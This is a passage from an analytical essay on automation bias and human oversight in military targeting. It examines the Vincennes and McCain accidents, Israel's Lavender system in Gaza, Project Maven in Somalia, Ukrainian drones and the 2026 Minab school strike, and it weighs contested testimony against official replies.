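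On the *McCain*, the captain had more manual control than the designers intended, which made the accident possible. Automation with a safeguard against accidental transfers would have been safer, at least for that task. In the Hornet case, the standby order looked like additional human control, but the officer who lifted it did not realize he was allowing the system to fire.

A remedy for one accident can raise the risk of another. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the US frigate *Stark* by mistake. The rules were then revised to emphasize that American commanders did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Crowe cited these rules in defending Rogers, whose crew had the *Stark* in mind when Flight 655 approached. The change made sense as protection against another such attack, but it may also have made captains quicker to fire at misidentified aircraft.

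### Did procurement cause the accidents?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause of each accident in the software's development years earlier. The US military has usually bought software through a waterfall process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers or sailors test it near the end. By then, major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing controls, leaves dangers undiscovered and makes it hard to fix the ones that testers do find.

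A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the second problem. The system's clock became less accurate the longer its computer ran, and a battery that had been on for a long time failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

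Ding examines the *Vincennes*, the 2003 Patriot accidents, the *McCain*, and one success, the planning software that the US Air Force used to evacuate more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021. He uses process tracing, which means working out what steps each theory predicts would lead to an outcome and then looking for evidence of them. The rival theories are those of normal accidents and high-reliability organizations, and he deliberately chose accidents that other researchers had used to illustrate them. His sources include declassified documents, an archived online forum about computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials.

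His best evidence is that people had pointed out dangers before the accidents. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued with his boss for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, sailors in the middle of a battle had to compare altitude readings from different moments. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The planners who modernized the *McCain*'s controls did not consult the Navy's own specialists in how people use equipment. These problems were foreseeable, and better-trained crews could only have worked around them.

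Hindsight could have colored Jaffe's account. An audit of Aegis by Congress's General Accounting Office is less open to that objection, because the auditors finished their interviews four months before the shootdown. They criticized the system's tests because crews could often guess when a simulated attack was coming and from which direction.

The success story is weaker evidence. Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that developed the planning tool, built it in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the growing number of flights overloaded the tool, engineers fixed it within 12 hours with users' help. This shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. But the tool scheduled flights and did not identify targets. Its worst likely failure would have left an aircraft without a refueling plane, forcing it to land somewhere that would not take its passengers. Ding acknowledges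 that one 17-day operation does not prove long-term safety.

His cases also don't rule out the rival explanations. The false missile track in the Hornet accident fits the normal accident theory, as he concedes, and the NTSB's emphasis on training and oversight supports the organizational one. Procurement alone cannot explain why an accident happened on a particular ship on a particular day. The *McCain*'s bridge system operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to cope with it, according to gCaptain, a maritime news site. To separate the effects of design and training, researchers would need to compare accident rates among similar ships or batteries that differed only in design or only in training.

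The study makes a convincing case that early design decisions contributed to all three accidents, but it does not show that they mattered more than training. Ding also doubts that the Navy has reformed its procurement, because he found no evidence that users would help redesign the *McCain*'s controls. This seems slightly too harsh, since sailors had asked for the physical throttles in the Navy's survey. But that survey came after ten people had died, about nine years after the Navy announced the original contract.

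### Cases that investigators do not see

Accident investigations begin with an accident, so they cannot show how often people prevent one. Suppose that crews overruled a system 200 times during a war, correctly in 195 cases and wrongly in 5, and that each wrong decision led to the loss of an aircraft. Investigators would study the five, all of which would seem to be evidence against letting people overrule the machine. No one would investigate the other 195, even if those decisions had saved far more lives.

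The *Vincennes* investigation contains a small part of the missing background. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft. Of these, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to civilian airliners. These figures help explain why the crew expected a fighter, but they don't include how often a crew had suspected an attack and correctly held fire. The Defense Science Board's review of Patriot is more informative than an ordinary accident report because it also counted the system's successes, but its published summary has no count of friendly aircraft that operators saved by questioning the system.

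The investigating service also has a stake in the result. Soon after the shootdown, Crowe told the public that Flight 655 had been diving and had left its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted these statements with Fogarty's findings that the plane was climbing and had stayed inside the corridor. Crowe then reviewed Fogarty's report for the Secretary of Defense. He accepted that the altitude reports were wrong, but argued that Iran bore the main responsibility and that Rogers had acted properly.

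Reports can also focus attention on the crew. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page *Vincennes* report and none to RCA. He argues that boards make this kind of omission because their members are mostly military operators and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. After the *McCain* collision, the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* called the accident avoidable. The Navy kept two other investigations confidential to protect the government in future lawsuits.

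Outside investigators can correct for some of this. The NTSB gave more weight to the Navy's poor oversight than to the crew's mistakes, and Singapore published its own safety investigation, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had reason to blame the Americans, but it also reported the fault in the British aircraft. These investigators still depended on the services involved for much of their evidence, and the British board said the US Army's cooperation had helped make the board's account accurate.

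Even good records leave some doubt. The tapes from the *Vincennes* proved that the airliner was climbing and that the crew's memories were wrong. But investigators could not extract data from the display system that Rogers and his senior officers used, so they had to rely partly on testimony to establish what those officers were looking at when the ship fired its missiles.

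## What has been observed in Gaza, Somalia and Ukraine

The public evidence on the recent wars in Gaza, Somalia and Ukraine consists of soldiers' testimony, the armed forces' replies, death counts and interviews with people who build the weapons. Outsiders have nothing comparable to the *Vincennes* tapes. The available sources describe targeting at the pace of real war, which no experiment has reproduced, but they rarely show how often people caught or missed mistakes.

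### How the Gospel and Lavender work

The Israeli military has used two main systems to propose targets in Gaza. Habsora, usually translated as the Gospel, points analysts to buildings and other structures that may be connected to armed groups. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) takes its title from figures that Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, gave for proposed targets, not strikes. He said analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the machine produced 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation.

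The Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched, according to an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call (summarized in Fortune, 2024). The underlying dataset included some civil defense workers, so Lavender may have treated a rescue worker's contacts and movements as signs of a militant.

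The exact inputs are not public. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Israeli military publications and found methods that could make people suspects because of whom they knew, which chat groups they had joined, or how often they moved or switched phones. People who have fled their homes also change addresses and borrow phones. The war could therefore have made more civilians look suspicious, in which case an error rate measured before the war would have been too low.

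Someone also had to decide what score was high enough to put a person on the list. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak explain that this threshold is adjustable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above 90 and 5 percent of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 17,000 people, of whom 16 percent are civilians. The error rate for the whole list is then about 10 percent, and a commander who hears only that average may not realize how weak the evidence is for the added names.

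A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to detect when a marked person is at a particular location. Intelligence staff described waiting for suspects to go home, where they were easier to find but their families were likely to be asleep. A strike on a wrongly identified person could therefore kill a whole household.

### The disputed 20 seconds

Six intelligence officers interviewed for the +972 investigation said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen someone. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

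The officers also described an internal assessment that found about one identification in ten was wrong. No outsider has audited that rate. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were misidentified, though the military did not necessarily attack everyone listed. Checking the target's sex could catch only the women among those 3,700, so it would miss a male civilian using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

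The Israeli military rejects this account. According to The Conversation, it said in reply to the 2024 investigation that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being in it does not make someone a target.

The dispute resumed in the fall of 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, and Rachel Szor. The film, named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, draws on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel. In Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the military lists seven objections, saying among other things that AI has never independently selected targets and that only authorized intelligence officers identify them.

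An Israeli military source gave more detail in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an intelligence officer who is not an analyst verifies it. Planners then prepare the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and an operational commander approves it, rejects it or sends it back. New information can still stop an approved strike. The source said the people in the film had typically seen only the beginning of this process.

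Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer may have spent 20 seconds on a name that other people examined later. The military's seven objections give no figure for how long anyone spent on a target. The later steps would have caught few misidentifications if the planners and lawyers relied on the same phone data as Lavender. A lawyer can reject a plan because it would kill too many civilians without learning that the target is also a civilian.

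Critics have raised fair questions about the film's sources. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article, argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers who did not make final decisions. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some witnesses were involved in final authorization. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that only one interviewee supports the film's most serious claim, that commanders approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. The military denies planning or approving any strike with an expected toll close to that.

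The testimony about quick checks has more support. Several officers described them in 2024. In GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that reporting had found very little time between the AI's output and the strikes. Manson also spoke to US officials who had studied Israel's methods. But accounts from a few officers cannot establish how long the typical check took across the whole military.

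### Thresholds that commanders set

Other reporting focuses less on the seconds spent on each target and more on what commanders allowed. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* draws on military records and accounts from more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military greatly expanded its set of targets, raised the number of civilians that officers could endanger in each attack, and removed a limit on how many its strikes could endanger each day. It fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined.

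*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes one change, an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers authorize attacks on low-ranking fighters even when up to 20 civilians might die. The military accepts that it used numerical thresholds, but says that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

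These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. A rule that lets a mid-ranking officer approve a strike endangering 20 civilians doesn't require the officer to approve it. But if officers under pressure approved almost every such proposal, the limit on their authority would work much like an automatic authorization. The military denies only that its "binding directives" ever granted such an authorization, which leaves open what officers did in practice. Records of how many proposals they rejected would help settle this.

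The officers in the Lavender investigation said they knew about the 10 percent error rate, so over-trust is not the only possible explanation for their quick approvals. If their superiors had told them to accept the lists anyway, they were following a policy, not showing automation bias. Training them to be more skeptical or giving them a better display would not have changed that policy.

Commanders can over-trust a system too. They may have relied on an error rate measured in calmer conditions, or assumed that the only possible mistake was naming the wrong person, overlooking the danger to the family in the same house. Or they may have understood the risk and accepted it. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the demand for destruction came first. According to a later Israeli newspaper account, about 48 hours into the war Prime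 Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By November 10, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or more than 400 a day.

Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The sequence of events fits that argument but does not prove it. Netanyahu reportedly also told the army to bring down buildings whether or not it had targets, which would not have required AI. AI probably mattered more to the attacks on individual junior militants, because finding tens of thousands of named people by hand would have taken much longer.

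### Somalia before and after Maven

For the US campaign in Somalia, unlike Gaza, there is a count of strikes and civilian deaths before and after a targeting tool arrived. On November 18, 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis by the journalist Namir Shabibi. The analysis found no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System, had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate (Shabibi, 2026). Project Maven's early tools were mainly image-recognition models that picked out people and vehicles in drone footage.

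US special forces in Somalia received these models in December 2017, according to Manson, who has written a book about the program. Shabibi compared the two years up to that month with the two years after it. The first, second and last rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's analysis. The third row can be calculated from the first two.

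| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Chance could easily explain the change in the last row, from about 9 of 64 strikes to at least 31 of 153.

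Shabibi points out that one of Maven's purposes was to find more targets faster, but also names other causes for the increase in strikes. In 2017, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

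The timing suggests that the new rules mattered more than Maven, at least at first. The Intercept (2019) dates the relaxation to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes between the designation and the end of that year, and 47 in 2018. Both figures average just under four a month, so the pace hardly changed during Maven's first year. It then jumped to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven could have contributed to that jump if the models had improved or analysts had learned to use them, but these counts provide no evidence that it did.

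Changes in reporting could also have affected the comparison. *Back Again* (2023) says Airwars' sources for Somalia include news media, US military statements, other investigators, government responses to information requests and Somali Twitter. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Amnesty's field investigation appeared in 2019 and drew attention to deaths that the military had denied. Researchers may therefore have found a larger share of the deaths in the second period.

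The counts also depend on which strikes Airwars includes. The same Airwars page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The low end of that range is below the 104 deaths in Shabibi's comparison, which covers only four years. Shabibi's comparison covers "alleged" strikes, so it probably includes some with weaker evidence of US involvement.

Official figures are far lower. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible. According to a document and a former special operations commander cited by The Intercept, the command might count every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If so, it would have recorded many identification errors as successes. The Intercept (2020) later reported that the command was reassessing several earlier strikes in light of Airwars' findings.

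Human analysts misidentified two of the civilians whose deaths the command eventually admitted. On April 1, 2018, a US strike near El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The military announced that it had killed five terrorists. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) reports that, according to the internal review, analysts had disagreed about who was in the vehicle and worked "under perceived pressure" to strike quickly. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), they mistook the woman and child for one adult man. Neither account attributes the mistake to Maven, although its models had arrived four months earlier.

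The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* cites an American with experience of both campaigns, who said that strikes in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as confirming that no civilians were present, and that the military required less in Africa. A force that relaxes its checks and adds new software in the same year can't tell from casualty counts what effect each change had.

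Manson reports that the first generation of models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and cost a third, Barakat, his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected the vehicle, but people decided that it was a threat, a decision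 they might never have faced without the software.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The published analysis includes no reply from the Pentagon. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the analysis that Airwars published, the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified. A senior US official credited AI with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but US Central Command later told reporters that it "did not know" whether this was true (*‘We want to use it for everything’*, The Independent, 2026).

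The Somalia figures therefore contradict the simple claim that adding Maven made the campaign safer for civilians, but they cannot show that the software made it more dangerous. Without records of which strikes used Maven, it could also have had a benefit that the figures don't reveal. Looser rules might have raised deaths per strike by more than better images lowered them.

### Ukrainian drone crews

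Ukrainian drone crews can hand over two separate tasks to software. In target recognition, the software marks a possible tank or gun in the drone's video. In final guidance, the operator chooses a target and the software steers the drone during the last part of the flight.

Automating a drone's final guidance has several advantages, even if a person still decides what to attack. Jamming is a strong reason to do it. An operator steering by radio loses control when the signal fails, often close to the target, while onboard software can keep the drone heading toward whatever the operator selected. The software can also correct the course faster than a person can when the target is a moving vehicle. If one operator can manage several drones, fewer people have to work within range of Russian weapons.

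Crews have less reason to delegate target recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because Russian forces camouflage them. It works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. At Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

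Matviyuk's estimate covers the targets a system misses, but not the objects it wrongly marks as targets. A system that finds 90 of 100 hidden vehicles but also marks 20 tractors misses far fewer vehicles than one that finds 45 and marks nothing else, but it is much more dangerous to farmers because its errors can lead to mistaken attacks. Matviyuk also speaks for a manufacturer, and what a few companies do does not show what every unit does at the front.

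In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. An experimental US Air Force system was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, but its confidence score was 90 percent, so a crew that relied on the score would have done worse than one that ignored it.

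Matviyuk nevertheless wants drones to depend on operators "less and less". Aero Center and the other companies keep a person in charge because they consider the danger to civilians too high without one. This practice may therefore change if recognition becomes more accurate.

### Why soldiers in the field may behave differently

The Ukrainian accounts fit the experiments fairly well. Like the West Point cadets, a drone operator can often look at the object and compare it with what the software has marked. The operator may also see the result within seconds. The reported practice in Gaza fits much less well with the Israeli experiment *Black Box Warfare*, whose participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from a machine than from a human officer.

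Workload is one likely reason. An Israeli intelligence official told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or about a month's work for 100 officers. That would be demanding but possible for a military at war, so the workload depended partly on how many names commanders wanted and how many reviewers they assigned. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

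Pressure from superiors, which was absent from the experiments, could lead even officers who distrust the machine to give quick approvals. The El Buur strike suggests that such pressure can cause mistakes without AI, though in that case the analysts felt pressure to hurry without being ordered to.

Repeated use of a machine that is usually right may also lead people to over-trust it. The aircraft and drone experiments were too short for participants to get used to such a machine. One officer quoted by Common Dreams said the staff checked Lavender's choices at first and later came to rely on the system. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, and is the best evidence in the testimony that over-trust played a part alongside orders. But the same change would have occurred if commanders had told everyone to stop checking.

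Anger probably made strikes easier to approve. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), some soldiers in the film described wanting to help destroy Hamas after the October 7 attacks, in which about 1,200 people died. In *AI at War*, Lamensch argues that AI targeting adds to this by turning people into data, so that operators can act quickly without much concern for them. Anger would also make an officer more willing to approve a human analyst's proposal, so it explains a high number of approvals better than it explains trust in a machine.

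Some of the contrast could come from how researchers and journalists collected their evidence. *Black Box Warfare* compared two sources of information, whereas the officers who spoke about Gaza described how they handled a machine's list, usually without a human list to compare it with. Officers who talk to journalists are also more likely to have seen something that disturbed them, and participants in an experiment may give the answer they think a responsible soldier should give.

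In Gaza, orders and thresholds seem to explain more than misplaced trust. The officers reportedly knew about the errors, and the rules changed on the first day of the war, before anyone could have become complacent. This conclusion depends on testimony that the military disputes.

The Israeli military could test these explanations if it kept records of when officers opened and approved each target. A sudden drop in review time after an order would point to command pressure. If review times were shortest on days with the longest lists, workload would be the better explanation. If review times fell slowly over several weeks while lists stayed about the same length, that would suggest officers had gradually stopped checking.

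## The Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city of about 80,000 people in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but people involved in it have described parts of it to reporters. Their accounts trace one mistaken target from the database to the strike, in more detail than is publicly available for most strikes in Gaza.

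Reports differ on the number of dead. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report from September, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), estimated nearly 200, including 120 children. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (ABC Color, 2026), a story by the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the most detailed breakdown. It lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

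Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. But the Tehran Times article *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* gives 168 as the figure for children and teachers combined, so some of the higher figures for children may include adults. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that every figure then available came from the Iranian government or its supporters.

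### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military organization. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

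In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database that the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database.

Nobody has explained publicly how those later reviews missed the school. In *Oops we did it again*, the commentator dolos suspects that analysts marked a similar site in Lamerd, which US forces hit the same day, "no change" during routine checks. That mistake would have been easy to make in Minab too. An analyst who compared images from 2019 and 2021 would have seen the same fence and playground in both, and could have truthfully reported that nothing had changed.

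The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) had well-known flaws. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. The Government Accountability Office criticized its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. Its replacement, MARS, is supposed to automate more of the work, but the changeover is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one outdated record can affect both.

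Old records were also common. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand targets there, and updating the most critical ones alone took more than a year. A former senior defense official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts have entered a possible target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike. The people doing the last checks before a war therefore have to catch years of accumulated mistakes.

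CNN reported in July that analysts had rushed to complete those checks and update thousands of records before the Iran war, but had not finished when the bombing began. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of that report, says they started with the targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. Fixed sites like the one in Minab came later. The targeting system warned that some records were years out of date, and a senior officer had to sign off before such a site could go on the target list. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

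The age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the painted field were already visible from above. The written information was older, since CNN's sources said that much of the military's information on the Guard site was more than ten years old. If both accounts describe the same file, reviewers accepted its "naval facility" label even though its image showed a school.

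Planners then entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Confidence that the site was military remained high through all the later human reviews, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would usually have asked for a computer comparison of older and newer satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did.

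It is also unclear whether commanders ordered the optional vetting step. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but does not establish whether this review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign.

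Nobody from Centcom's civilian harm team reviewed the site. The team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut such teams across the Pentagon. These reviews were not required but had become routine. The officials who described the inquiry did not know whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

### Did people rely too much on Maven?

The main accounts disagree about how much the software mattered.

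| Account | Who spoke | Main explanation | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or failed to record them | AI did not cause the error and might have caught it |
| CNN, July | Three people familiar with the decisions | Commanders bypassed warnings to save time | Databases warned that records were old |
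| Bloomberg in the Los Angeles Times, September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry | Old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data |
| Palantir, September | A company spokesperson | The company is not responsible for the data | No evidence that the software was at fault |

Most of these claims are compatible. Nobody disputes that the military record was wrong or that people created it. Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike, before investigators had submitted their findings. It mostly addresses the suspicion that AI had picked the school. Bloomberg's sources made a different point, that Maven may have affected how carefully people checked a target already in the system.

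That would be automation bias by omission. If a planner at Centcom believed that Maven checked for stale data, they would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that a target had passed the check, and might not have checked the data themselves. If Palantir is right about what the software was for, Maven did no such check.

There is no good evidence that software "chose" the school, for example by examining satellite images and wrongly labelling an unknown building as a barracks. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarizes documents while the military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Even if Claude had the larger role, it could have suggested the Minab site only because people had classified it as military years earlier.

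Maven's recommendation could itself still have misled a reviewer. Someone who saw the site near the top of a ranked list might have thought the ranking meant the intelligence was good, when it may only have meant that the Guard's navy was a high priority. Following the recommendation for that reason would be an error of commission. The published accounts don't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

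CNN's report is harder to reconcile with either kind of automation bias. A commander who sees a warning that the data are years old and approves the target anyway has knowingly accepted a risk. The two explanations may apply to different people, with senior officers overriding the warnings at one stage and staff at a later stage assuming that Maven would catch any problem. It would help to know whether the warnings were still visible once a target was in Maven. If they disappeared after the sign-off, later reviewers had no way of knowing that the record had never been updated.

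Palantir's statement doesn't contradict Bloomberg's sources, because software can do everything its contract requires and still make its users less careful. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that users of tools like Maven often expect things that aren't in the contract. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying fault, and the officials may have an interest in blaming expectations about software, since that could draw attention away from whoever approved the list. The officials also could not explain why staff had expected Maven to catch outdated data, or say how many had.

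The US military has made similar mistakes without modern AI. *The Bunker* (2026), published by the Washington watchdog group POGO, recalls that a B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after a series of errors in identifying the building. In 2015, an American gunship destroyed an Afghan hospital that the military had misidentified as a Taliban outpost, killing 42 people. An error like the one in Minab could therefore have happened without Maven. Maven's larger contribution may have been to let Centcom prepare so many targets so quickly that few of them were rechecked.

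The Pentagon's own findings could settle some of this. Hegseth announced the investigation on March 13 and promised to share the truth once he had it. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led it and submitted the results in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end". Cohen reported in July that Centcom was still holding the report. By then nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all relevant imagery and other evidence. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay was due to failures going back years that needed more examination.

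The Pentagon had still released nothing by November 27, according to ABC Color, and the US government had not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The explanation that staff relied too heavily on Maven therefore rests on anonymous officials who spoke to one news organization. Their account is detailed, and CNN independently reported the old data and the staff cuts, but the claim about what staff expected from Maven has no independent support.

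### What would have spared the school?

A fully automated system working from the same database would have attacked the same building, and no human reviewer would have had a chance to notice the playground. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' mistake because it can take in far more information than they can. That supports automating the search for errors much more strongly than automating the approval, since a system that compares images well can still be working from the wrong list of protected sites.

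A slower review alone might not have helped either. Analysts had looked at the building several times when no war was imminent, and the record stayed wrong. Extra days before the war would have helped mainly if analysts had spent them on the fixed sites whose records they had not yet updated. Starting with mobile missiles made sense, since they threatened American forces and their positions went out of date fastest. But buildings don't move, so commanders could have left the fixed sites with the oldest records off the first day's list. That would have had a military drawback, because the plan was to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. The number of targets it would have removed is not public.

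The most promising remedy is a check that does not depend on the database. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the school's courtyard. Suppose an analyst needed half an hour per target to look at one recent image and search for the place online. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. They would only have had to judge whether each place still looked like a military site, a much simpler task than a full update of the kind that took more than a year for North Korea.

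The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). If a check needed as few resources as estimated above, it would be hard to argue that it was not feasible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

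Even an independent check could have failed, because someone has to act on the result. The analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but no one acted on the information. Linking that analyst's tool to the target database might have saved the school if someone had read the remark before approving the strike. This is uncertain, because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they did receive.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

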